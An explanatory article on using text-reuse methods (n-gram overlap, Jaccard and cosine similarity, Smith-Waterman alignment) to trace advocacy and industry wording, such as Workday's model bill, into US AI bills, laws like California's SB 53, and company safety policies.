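# Tracing advocacy language into AI laws and company policies through text reuse

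## What text tracing measures and the AI terms it follows

Text tracing compares documents to find out whether wording in one appeared earlier in another. In AI policy, people use it to investigate where the language of a law, an international declaration or a company's safety rules came from. For example, in early 2024 a reporter obtained a template for a state AI law that Workday, a large maker of human-resources software, had been promoting to state lawmakers. The template's rules covered an automated tool only if its maker or user had designed or modified it to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision, meaning one that affects a person's access to things like a job, a home or a loan. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, almost the same line appeared in bills in at least six states. Critics objected that an employer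 could escape the rules by maintaining that a human had the last word. "It creates a loophole that swallows the entire law," said Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. Workday replied that a law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from decisions for which an informed person remains accountable.

### Match, borrowing and influence

Here, Workday's template is the source text, the earlier document the wording may have come from, and each state bill is a target text. Text reuse is the appearance of the same or lightly edited wording in both. How much that reuse proves depends on which of three claims someone makes about it.

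The weakest claim is that two passages match, meaning that some method scores them as similar enough to count. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2024) and the Illinois General Assembly's HB 5116 define an automated decision tool in identical words, as an AI system "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to" make consequential decisions or be "a controlling factor" in making them. Anyone with the two texts can check this match, but it doesn't show how the wording got into either bill.

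But whether a bill counts as a match depends on the rule used. The Record listed a Connecticut bill because key language in it was nearly verbatim. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, counted a bill only if at least ten sentences of the template had close counterparts in it. Connecticut's bill fell short, and an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed qualified. A reporter looking for one important clause and a program counting sentences measure somewhat different things.

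Borrowing means that the wording of the target text came from the source text, directly or through other documents. Claiming it requires evidence of a route by which the wording could have passed between the texts, as well as similar wording. There is such a route in Connecticut, where the bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered its ideas. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. That denial doesn't rule out borrowing, since a drafter in Illinois could have copied the clause from another state's bill without hearing from the company. Maroney also convened a working group of legislators from many states to harmonize their bills, and a Workday executive presented to it.

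The dates in the Workday case don't settle where the shared definition came from. The definition in California Legislature's *AB 331* (2023), as amended on 16 March 2023, is identical to the later Washington and Illinois versions and predates the news about the template by roughly a year. Center for Technological Responsibility's *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025) gives the template a version date of 7 March 2024, after all six bills were introduced, but that is probably when a copy became public, not when Workday wrote it. The matching words are consistent with three explanations. Workday may have supplied the sentence to California in 2023, Workday may have copied it from California's bill, or both may have used a third document that nobody has yet identified.

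Influence is the strongest claim. It means that the target text would have been different if the source's writers had not acted. For example, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 in February 2024 after her earlier bill, AB 331, failed. Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse said of AB 2930 that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". But *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) described the new bill as "largely similar" to AB 331, so Bauer-Kahan already had the clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2930* (2024), calls the bill "author-sponsored", a label for bills that a legislator brings forward without an outside sponsor. Morse's statement is consistent with this, since he claimed only a contribution. Borrowing from AB 331 is close to certain, but whether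 Workday influenced this clause remains open.

The record of who supported the 2023 bill does not settle the question either. He reported that Workday had also backed that bill, but the April 2023 committee analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331*, does not list the company among the registered supporters. The analysts traced the bill's provisions to the five principles in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They explained that "controlling factor" would mean in practice that the tool's output must ultimately determine the decision, but they gave no origin for the phrase.

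Advocates can also influence a law or policy without any of their wording appearing in it. The requirement in the 2010 US health care law that individuals buy insurance had conservative origins. Mitt Romney, who signed a similar rule in Massachusetts, said he got the idea from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. Ideas can spread this way through conversation, and a search for copied sentences would miss them.

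### The documents

Traces of AI policy draw on several kinds of document, which differ a good deal in purpose and force.

| Document | Purpose | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy paper | To argue for a policy, sometimes with definitions that a drafter can lift | Nobody |
| Model bill | To give lawmakers a template they can adapt | Nobody |
| Bill | To put a proposed law before a legislature | Nobody until enactment |
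| Statute | To set the law | Everyone within its scope |
| Executive order | To direct the agencies under a president or governor | Those agencies, and companies where existing statutes allow; a successor can rescind it |
| Summit declaration | To record what governments agreed at an international meeting | The signatories, politically but not legally |
| Company safety policy | To set out how a developer will test its models and respond to risks | The company, mainly by its own promise |

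Groups on any side of an issue can write a model bill. Pham and colleagues compared Workday's template with two others, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), and noted that the term applies whether a bill is good or bad. The Lawyers' Committee and ALEC published their texts, but Workday marked its draft confidential, so outsiders could not compare it with other texts until a copy got out.

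Bills need more care than the table suggests, because one bill number can cover several versions of the text. When AB 331 was introduced in January 2023, it was a short statement of intent with no definition of a decision tool. The March amendment added the "controlling factor" clause. But the 3 July 2024 version of its successor, AB 2930, has "substantial factor" in its definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Workday changed its position on AB 2930 from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes to the bill, as Pluribus News reported in *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*, though that alone does not show that the phrase "substantial factor" was the reason.

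Tracing the wrong version of a bill can therefore turn up a match that lawmakers later deleted, or miss one they added. This may partly explain the disagreement about Connecticut. Maroney said in early 2024 that his bill was still changing, and the ACLU and Brown researchers analyzed only the most recent version of each bill.

Company safety policies used to be entirely voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Wording can now move from voluntary policies into statutes, and from statutes back into policies as companies rewrite them to comply.

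### Three AI terms

A **frontier model**, in ordinary use, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models at the top of a larger class, foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing to build and can then power many applications. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Such a list goes out of date within months, so a statute needs a more lasting definition. The definition in SB 53 begins with a "foundation model that was trained" (quoted in K&L Gates' *Navigating the AI Employment Landscape in 2026*, 2026) and goes on to specify a quantity of computing. Other texts define the term differently, so two documents can both use it and cover different models.

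A **compute threshold** is a rule that applies to a model once the computing operations used to train it exceed a set number. These are usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. SB 53 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since rescinded) both set the number at 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, would need about 116 days of continuous running to reach it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this general kind "often imperfect but necessary", and recommend that lawmakers keep a way to revise them.

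A **dangerous capability** is an ability of an AI model that could enable severe harm, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but has to test the model itself to identify its capabilities. The phrase is also harder to trace than a number because it consists of two common English words, and a government or company can express the same idea in many other ways.

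### From plagiarism software to AI bills

Legal researchers adopted the method from other fields. Its most familiar use is probably plagiarism software, which looks for runs of words that two documents share. Biologists had a related problem with genes and proteins, because long sequences can contain similar stretches surrounded by unrelated material. By 1981 they had algorithms that could find the best-matching stretch.

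*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) applied such an algorithm to legislation from the US Congress of 2009–10. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on experts to judge whether two bills proposed the same thing, often from summaries. That works badly when a law absorbs parts of many bills. The health care law is an extreme example. The bill that became this 906-page law began as six pages about mortgages for service members.

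The researchers split 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills into sections and searched for passages that proposed the same legal power or duty. Of the health care law's 432 substantive sections, 312 aligned with sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. About a quarter of those 204 bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican lawmaker opposed the final law. One provision, on break time for nursing mothers at work, also had evidence beyond the text, because Representative Carolyn Maloney said on her website that it came from a bill of hers.

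Wilkerson and colleagues wrote that text reuse methods "cannot establish causality" and that their own claims of influence rested on assumptions and context. They also suggested using these methods to connect bills with model language from interest groups. Pham and colleagues did this for AI, with 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. Their results largely replicated The Record's comparison, which is some reassurance about both because the two used very different methods.

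### Who wants a trace

Policy staff need the least from text tracing. A legislative aide facing hundreds of AI bills wants to know which ones are near-copies of a text the office has already analyzed, and a text match is enough to identify them.

Journalists generally want to find borrowing, as in the Workday case, where the story was that a company's private draft had reached the statehouses. Critics want to find it too, because once they know of a weakness in one bill, they can look for it in others. Scherer (2024), in *Written Testimony Against WA HB 1951*, told Washington legislators that he had been tracking such bills across the country, that theirs was among the weakest, and that its "controlling factor" requirement would let companies easily avoid the act.

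Advocates use traces both as warnings and as evidence of success. *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), by the Communications Workers of America, a union, lists the "Workday Bills" under "Bad Legislation" and counts them in at least 11 states. The union took the figure from a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology and gives no rule for what qualifies, so it isn't comparable with The Record's six. The Lawyers' Committee can cite the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 as a success. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) says the committee's model bill "explicitly served as the foundation" for that act. The ACLU, which co-wrote the study, endorsed the act, and one of its lawyers criticized Workday's model in the press. Those positions are relevant when reading the study, although it applied the same counting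 rule to every template.

Funders have the hardest question to answer. When a foundation decides whether to renew a grant, it wants to know whether the work it paid for influenced a law, meaning that the law would have read differently without that work. The foundation may be tempted to accept a matching paragraph in the statute as evidence, and the grantee has an obvious reason to offer it.

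## Choosing, dating and cleaning the documents

A grantee that shows a funder one matching paragraph has compared only its own paper with the law. That comparison can't show whether the paragraph also appeared in an older statute or another group's model bill. When the real source is missing from the collection, researchers tend to credit the next-best match.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in question-answering software built on a collection of 947 AI policy documents. When the collection lacked a recent document, the software often retrieved an older, related one and could give a confident but wrong answer based on it. It also sometimes retrieved passages from the wrong country, because governments reuse each other's terms. A person reading a list of matches can make the same two mistakes.

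### From a claim to a list of documents

Writing down the claim before collecting documents shows which ones are needed and stops the researcher from trying passage after passage until something matches. A checkable claim names a passage, a version of the law or policy, and a source. "Advocates shaped California's AI law" is too vague. A more specific claim might be that the list of ten topics a company's safety framework must cover, in SB 53 as enacted, took its wording from a particular think tank's paper. Checking this requires the paper and its earlier drafts, every version of SB 53, and anything older that contains a similar list.

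The older material is the easiest part to overlook, but the target document sometimes points to it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the enacted text, includes findings in which the Legislature praises the recommendations of a state working group and notes that major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. One of the ten topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards. So the other possible sources compared with the think tank's paper should include the working group's report, the companies' own policies, industry papers, earlier bills such as California's SB 1047, and the publications of standards bodies.

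Other governments belong on the list too. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Some states reproduced a template from the nonprofit TeachAI nearly word for word, while Wisconsin presented material as "borrowed from" Washington State. Without the TeachAI template, it would look as if one state that used it had copied another. Wisconsin's passages would have no visible source if Washington's document were missing, and someone might credit the nonprofit with the most similar text.

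### How the ACLU and Brown study chose its bills

Pham and colleagues needed a broad set of bills to search for near-copies of three model bills. They took bill texts from Open States, a bill-tracking project run by the company Plural Policy, and kept those introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They started in 2023 because ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and many states held no regular session in 2022. They stopped in April 2025 to finish their analysis. They therefore could not detect borrowing in bills introduced outside that period of about 27 months.

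They then searched for about fifty keywords. A bill qualified if it contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase like "automated decision" even once. Otherwise it needed at least four keyword hits, or enough hits relative to its length. They left out the bare acronym "AI", partly because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian and "AI/AN" often stands for American Indian and Alaska Native.

Rules like these miss some AI bills and let in some irrelevant documents. The initial search missed Utah's SB 131, which the researchers already knew to be an AI bill, so they added the phrase "Information Technology Act" to catch it. That fix only works for bills the team already knows about. The rules also let in a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural-issues contest. An irrelevant resolution does little harm to a trace because it won't resemble any template, though it does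 lower any percentage calculated over the whole sample. Missing a bill is worse because nothing in the results shows that a match was lost.

The search and the exclusions left 1,804 bills, 240 of them federal. The main choices, apart from the keywords, could each hide borrowing:

| Choice | Effect | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Drop bills with "fiscal", "budget" or "appropriation" in the title | Removed about 89 bills | AI clauses that lawmakers put into budget bills |
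| Drop Puerto Rico's bills | Removed more than 20 bills, all in Spanish | Wording that a drafter translated from an English template |
| Trim bills longer than 5,000 words | Cut 245 bills to 23% of their words on average | Copied sentences that sit far from any AI keyword |
| Keep only the most current version | Left one text per bill | Wording that lawmakers deleted, and the date when surviving wording arrived |

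For the long bills, the researchers kept the first 1,000 characters, plus 1,000 characters before and 2,000 after each keyword. This kept about 89% of the words in the whole sample, but all the cuts came from the long bills, which have the most room for copied passages. A template's section on penalties or data security may contain no AI terms, so trimming can remove a bill's copy of that section and drop the bill below the study's ten-sentence cutoff. The researchers suggested trimming by sentence or paragraph in future work.

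### Why one version per bill is not enough

Keeping only the latest version is the most serious of these choices for anyone asking where wording came from, because it discards the earlier drafts. Plural's *SB 53*, the bill's page on Open States, lists ten dated texts, from the introduced version of 7 January 2025 to the law of 29 September. A download in mid-April would have captured the text of 27 March, but five amended versions were still to come, so a match in that text might not have survived into the law. A download made today that keeps only the latest text would miss any wording that an advocate got into the February version and an opponent got out by July.

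The full set of versions also narrows down when a clause was added. If it is absent from the 23 May version and present in the 8 July version, a researcher can concentrate on the letters, hearings and committee papers from between those dates. Plural's page for SB 53 links to thirteen committee and floor analyses, which are a good place to start.

With only one version of a bill, it can be unclear which text came first. Pham and colleagues counted four bills from 2023 as highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, which wasn't released until December of that year. The wording may have appeared in those bills first, or the committee and the bills' drafters may have used the same older text. Lawmakers may also have amended some of the bills in 2024, after the model bill came out, since many legislatures work in two-year sessions. Earlier versions of the bills would help to separate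 these explanations.

For policy staff checking live bills, the current text is the right one to use. A claim about origins needs all the versions.

### Dating the wording

A document's official date is often not when its text was written. AGORA's record of SB 53 displays the September text under the line "Proposed 2025-01-07". The bill was proposed on that date, but the September text cites the governor's report on frontier AI, which did not exist in January. Sorting documents by that field would date some of SB 53's wording months too early, and could make the law look like the source of a paper it had copied from.

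For bills, the remedy is to date each version separately. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the bill's actions day by day, including each amendment. Plural dates the final legislative text, the "enrolled" version, to 17 September, while LegiScan records enrollment on 23 September. This discrepancy is harmless because the bill was last amended on 5 September.

Other documents often can't be dated so exactly. For each one, researchers can record the earliest date the wording could have existed and the date by which it certainly did. For a research paper, the later date is when the first public draft containing the passage appeared, which can be long before the journal version. For the Workday template, outsiders have only the later date, March 2024. If two documents' date ranges overlap, the direction of borrowing can't be determined without other evidence.

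Guidance documents can be harder to date than bills. Memon and colleagues found no version history in 72% of the school documents, and their comparison gives no date for Connecticut's or Indiana's guidance.

### Cleaning the text

Researchers have to convert the documents to plain text before a program can compare them. Legislatures publish bills as PDF, HTML, XML or word-processor files, and Pham and colleagues had to remove line numbers and other unwanted material from the PDFs. A line number left in the middle of a sentence can lower its similarity score.

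Markup causes subtler errors. Many bills show deleted words in strikethrough and new words in color or underlining. An HTML file usually keeps those marks as tags, but software that extracts text from a PDF may drop them and keep the struck-out words, so a clause that lawmakers removed appears to still be in the bill. Bills that amend existing law also reprint parts of that law, so a program may treat decades-old wording as new. The conventions vary even within one state. California's SB 1047 marked changes between versions of the bill but not changes to existing law, while SB 354 marked both. Any important match is worth checking by eye against the official page.

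### What the public collections hold

Three collections supply most of the targets for US work. Open States covers the most legislatures. Plural's *TOOLS AND API* lists all 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and Congress, with the full text of every version. Open States' *Bulk Data* offers files for each legislative session and a monthly copy of the whole database. The project scrapes its bill data from legislatures' websites. Some bills have no text, a problem a Plural help page addresses, so a researcher should count the empty records before concluding that a state has no matches.

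LegiScan's *National Legislative Datasets* provides weekly snapshots of bill, vote and legislator data for the states, D.C. and Congress, but not Puerto Rico. A saved snapshot is useful because it shows what the record contained on a given Sunday. LegiScan's complete text collection, about 350 gigabytes, is available on inquiry.

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is much smaller and covers more kinds of document. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University runs it with researchers at Purdue. It holds about 1,000 documents, most of them US government proposals in English, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. It has grown quickly, from a 13.7-megabyte file in the Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2024) to 37 megabytes in the release of 16 June 2026. Its editors try to include all federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, whether proposed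 or enacted, but they collect state, foreign and company documents ad hoc, according to the Observatory's *Documentation*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) had 883 AGORA documents after leaving out those from foreign governments and private companies, so there can't be many of either.

Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) report in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that one person decides whether each document belongs in the archive, and that a bill that mentions AI only in its findings does not qualify. The editors also split large laws, such as the annual defense authorization act, into separate records, which a researcher has to recombine before counting laws. AGORA is a good place to find documents, but its full texts are unofficial copies and may be out of date, so quotations should come from the official source.

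Counts of AI bills vary widely between sources. When Brown University (2026) launched a public portal for AI bills, its team wrote that lawmakers had introduced over 1,000 in three years. The portal's own library, which draws on LegiScan, held 5,000 bills at launch, according to the MacArthur Foundation. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) looked only at titles and found 558 AI bills among the 82,967 bills in six Congresses. Readers can't interpret a statement like "5% of AI bills copied this template" without knowing which set of bills it refers to.

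Researchers can look for gaps by checking one list against another. CAID's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver, compares bills from Plural with a separate list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. All three collections consist mainly of official documents, so the researcher has to gather the other half of the corpus, which includes advocacy papers, model bills and industry submissions, by hand.

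### Recovering old company policies

Companies can replace a safety policy on their websites at any time, but others have saved the old versions of the best-known policies. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. A website announced in *Side by Side Comparison of RSP Versions* lets readers compare these versions section by section. METR has also written example frameworks, so it belongs on the list of possible sources too.

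For other policies, the usual tool is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. The researcher enters the policy's old address and opens the copies in order, looking for the last one without the passage and the first one with it. The passage went online between those dates. If the policy is a PDF, the researcher has to search for the file's address separately, because a company can replace the file without changing the page that links to it. Copies may be months apart, which leaves a wide range of possible dates, and some pages have no copies.

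The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to these policies. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That clause doesn't require the company to keep the old version online, so it is still worth saving a copy.

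### Documents that nobody published

Some of the most important documents never reach any archive. A lobbyist may email a legislator a draft clause or a redline, a copy of a bill marked up with the changes the lobbyist wants. Suppose a company sends a redline in May, the amended bill appears in July, and the company publishes a position paper with the same wording in August. The public dates would make the bill look like the source of the paper's wording. Public records requests, lobbying disclosures and interviews can sometimes reveal these exchanges, though many legislatures exempt much of their correspondence from disclosure.

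Relying on leaks makes the collection of documents uneven. Pham and colleagues could search for Workday's template only because a copy leaked, and other companies may have circulated templates that never did. Their study therefore can't show whether Workday was unusually active or its template just happened to leak, and counting matches for each template would not fairly compare industry with civil rights groups.

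Searching only for successes creates a similar bias. Of the 558 congressional bills with AI titles, 14 became law. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed. A corpus of enacted laws therefore leaves out most of the bills in which a proposal could have appeared and failed. The choice of source documents can introduce the same bias, because an advocacy group will naturally point to the one paper that resembles a statute. A fair search includes everything the group proposed on the subject in those years, along with its rivals' proposals. Without the full list, readers can't tell whether the group had one match from a single paper or one match from thirty.

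## Finding passages that two documents share

A fair search can turn up ten versions of a bill and dozens of papers to compare with each one. Few people could read that many pairs carefully, so a program usually makes the first comparison. The programs differ mainly in how much a passage can be edited and still be matched, and in whether they compare whole documents or parts of them.

A single clause shows the differences. California's SB 53 covers models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Suppose a drafter in another state changes this to "computing power more than 10^26 total integer or floating-point operations". The drafter has replaced "greater" with "more" and added "total", but the legal meaning is nearly the same.

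### Exact phrases

An exact search fails if a single character differs, so a search for the whole original clause would miss the edited version. A search for "integer or floating-point operations" would find both. Searching for several short, unusual fragments of a passage therefore usually works better than searching for the whole passage. A search for the compute clause can also fail because software that extracts text from a PDF can turn the superscript in 10^26 into "1026", and because some drafters write "floating point" without the hyphen.

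An exact match on a rare phrase is the easiest kind of evidence for other people to check, and finding one takes no special software. But the researcher has to know which phrase to look for, so this method can confirm a suspicion but will rarely find a passage nobody suspected. According to Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, Google also takes only short strings and returns many pages that have nothing to do with legislation.

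### Overlapping word sequences

To find matches without choosing phrases in advance, a program can list every run of k consecutive words in each text. Computer scientists call these runs n-grams or shingles. With k = 3, the nine words of the original clause give seven runs, starting with "computing power greater", "power greater than" and "greater than 10^26". The ten words of the edited clause give eight runs. The two clauses share only two runs, "integer or floating-point" and "or floating-point operations".

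The usual score for this overlap is the Jaccard ratio. It divides the number of distinct runs that occur in both texts by the number that occur in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two sets of runs. For the compute clause, the ratio is 2 / (7 + 8 − 2) = 2/13, or about 0.15. That is a low score for two clauses that say nearly the same thing. The reason is that each changed word breaks up to k runs, so the score depends heavily on the length of run that the researcher picks:

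| Words per run | Runs in both clauses | Runs in either clause | Jaccard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Short runs of words survive editing, but they include phrases like "for purposes of" that appear in thousands of unrelated bills. Matches between longer runs are seldom coincidental, but two small edits can leave none intact. Studies of legislation have mostly used runs of four to ten words.

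### Why a long bill hides a copied clause

The Jaccard ratio works reasonably well for two texts of similar length, but badly when a short text sits inside a long one. Suppose a lawmaker pastes a 200-word template, unchanged, into a 20,000-word bill. The template has 196 five-word runs and the bill has 19,996. All 196 occur in both, but the ratio is still below 0.01, about what two unrelated bills might get from standard legal phrases.

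Other whole-document measures have the same weakness. The most common is cosine similarity on a "bag of words", which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. If a(w) and b(w) are the counts of word w in the two documents, the similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σ a(w)·b(w) / ( √Σ a(w)² · √Σ b(w)² )

where each sum runs over all the words. By this measure "I kicked the ball" and "kicked the I ball" are identical. And if a lobbyist writes one page of a 900-page bill, as Data Science for Social Good puts the problem, the counts from the other 899 pages swamp it.

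Dividing the number of shared runs by the number of runs in the shorter text partly fixes this problem. The pasted template would then score 196/196, or 1. But the score still doesn't depend on where the shared runs appear in the long document, so a hundred common phrases scattered over 900 pages count as much as a hundred in a single paragraph.

In *FindMyText*, Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took passages of about half a page, edited them lightly and surrounded them with unrelated text. They also made decoys by shuffling and paraphrasing documents until no shared stretch was longer than a sentence or two. Methods that compared whole documents often ranked the decoys above the real copies. Counting shared runs of text worked better, and a method that also checked whether the runs came in the same order, with similar spacing, was almost perfect. The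 researchers made the test difficult on purpose, and used web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers instead of bills. Still, the task is a lot like looking for a think tank's paragraph inside a long statute, with a rival group's paper on the same topic as a decoy.

Whole-document similarity is useful for finding bills on the same subject. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) tested whether similarity scores could predict which state bills the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed together in its topic tables. Local alignment beat cosine similarity by only about a tenth on their measure. The small difference isn't surprising, since two bills on one topic can share a vocabulary without sharing a passage.

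### Local alignment

Local alignment, the technique that came from biology, scores only the best-matching stretch of two texts. The studies of legislation mostly use a version called the Smith-Waterman algorithm. It fills in a table with one row for each word of the first text and one column for each word of the second, using this rule for every cell:

H(i,j) = max( 0, H(i−1,j−1) + s, H(i−1,j) − g, H(i,j−1) − g )

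H(i,j) is the score of the best alignment that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. The score for pairing those two words, s, is positive if they are the same and negative if they differ. The penalty g applies to a gap, meaning a word in one text that has no partner in the other. H(i,j) is the highest score from four options: starting a new alignment at 0, pairing the two words, skipping a word of the first text, or skipping a word of the second. Any cell beyond the top or left edge of the table counts as 0.

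The table below compares the original compute clause (rows) with the edited one (columns). The weights come from Data Science for Social Good's page, where s is 2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and g is 1.

| | computing | power | more | than | 10^26 | total | integer | or | floating-point | operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computing | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
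| power | 1 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| greater | 0 | 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| than | 0 | 2 | 2 | **5** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **7** | **6** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| integer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | **8** | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| floating-point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | **12** | 11 |
| operations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | **14** |

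The first cell pairs "computing" with "computing" and has a score of 0 + 2 = 2. Pairing "power" with "power" adds 2 more. The next words, "greater" and "more", differ. Pairing them gives 4 − 1 = 3, while moving from the cell above or the cell to the left gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the cell's score is 3. The score then rises to 7 at "10^26". The inserted word "total" has no match, so the best option is to skip it, which subtracts 1. The last four words match, bringing the score to 14.

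To recover the passage, the program starts from the highest score in the table and works backward through the cells that produced it until it reaches a zero. The bold cells mark this path. It pairs "greater" with "more", leaves "total" unpaired and matches everything else. The eight matches add 2 points each, and the mismatch and the gap subtract 1 each.

The zero in the rule makes the alignment local because it lets the score start again wherever the texts begin to agree. The pair would therefore still score at least 14 if each version of the clause were in the middle of a 900-page bill. Without the zero, a long run of unrelated text before the clause would build up a negative score too large for the clause to offset.

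The gaps and mismatches also show what someone changed. Wilkerson and colleagues aligned the 2010 health care law's section on break time for nursing mothers with an earlier Senate bill, S. 1244. The matching text covered only 59% of one section and 55% of the other, so comparing the two sections from end to end would have rated them as rather dissimilar. One of the gaps shows a change that a similarity score alone would not have shown. The bill required an employer to "make reasonable efforts to provide" a private place, but the law dropped those words and required the employer to provide one, which is a stricter duty.

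### What an alignment score depends on

Teams choose different weights. Slides in Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector* (2015) use −2 for a mismatch and −0.5 for a gap. With those weights, leaving both "greater" and "more" unpaired lowers the score less than pairing them does, and the compute clause scores 14.5.

Wilkerson and colleagues compared characters instead of words. Each matching character added 2 points and each mismatch subtracted 1. Starting a gap subtracted 5, and each character in it subtracted another 0.5, so one long insertion lowers the score less than many short ones of the same total length. This suits legislation fairly well, since a drafter who adds an exception normally adds it in one place. But the weights came from genetics, and the researchers left tuning them for bills to later work. Scores from different programs are therefore on different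 scales, and a cut-off from one study can't be applied to another without adjustment.

Scores also grow with the length of the match. In an example from Linder and colleagues, who used their own weights, a tax-credit passage of about 37 words in a New Jersey bill scored 108 against a North Carolina bill. A nine-word clause can't come close to that score, even if it is copied perfectly. This is a problem for AI laws, where the number in a compute threshold or the phrase "controlling factor" may matter more than several pages of definitions. Such short clauses will be far down a list sorted by score, so it makes sense to search for them separately.

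### Discarding unlikely pairs first

The table for the compute clause has 90 cells, but a table for two bills of 10,000 words each would have 100 million. A study of legislation also has to compare many pairs. Wilkerson and colleagues had 119,704 distinct sections from the bills of the 111th Congress, which make 7.2 billion pairs. They estimated that a standard plagiarism-detection program would have taken more than 2,000 hours on one small server.

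So the researchers first discarded the pairs of sections that had little chance of matching. Their program listed every run of ten words that occurred more than once and stored the runs as hashes, short codes that a computer can compare much faster than text. From this list it built an inverted index, which shows the sections that contain each run. The researchers left out very common runs, because they assumed such text rarely expresses a policy idea, and kept only pairs of sections with at least five runs in common. That left about 1.6 million pairs, or one in 4,500. The filtering and the alignment together took about an hour on many processors working in parallel.

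A filter like this limits what the alignment can find. An unbroken match must be at least 14 words long to contain five different ten-word runs. The compute clause has only nine words, so even an exact copy would not get a pair of sections through the filter unless the surrounding text also matched. Wilkerson and colleagues repeated the process with five-word runs and found no difference in their validation results, but they were looking for whole policy provisions, which are usually much longer than a compute threshold.

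Linder and colleagues considered the ten-word rule too strict for state bills because drafters change state names and formatting as they copy. They used the search engine Elasticsearch to find the 500 most similar bills for each bill, and aligned it only with those. A fixed limit could miss some copies of a very widely copied bill, but they tried other limits and found that every bill had fewer than 500 others with even a modest alignment score.

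The best-known tool of this kind is the Legislative Influence Detector. Fellows in a data science program at the University of Chicago built it in 2015 to compare more than 500,000 state bills with each other and with 2,400 pieces of model legislation. The team estimated that aligning everything could take thousands of years, so they used Elasticsearch to select the 100 most similar documents for each query and ran the Smith-Waterman algorithm only on those. According to *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), a search that had taken days by hand took seconds. The system found 45,405 instances of reuse between bills and 14,137 between model legislation and bills. In one case, the text of a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill nearly matched that of a 2012 Louisiana bill, and most of the differences were misspellings or changes such as "16" for "sixteen".

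The first step in this design ranks whole documents by their overall similarity, so it might drop a 900-page bill that contains one copied page before any alignment takes place. Local alignment was meant to catch such passages, which whole-document comparison can miss. The team doesn't discuss this weakness on its page. Splitting the bills into sections before the search, as Wilkerson and colleagues did, greatly reduces the risk.

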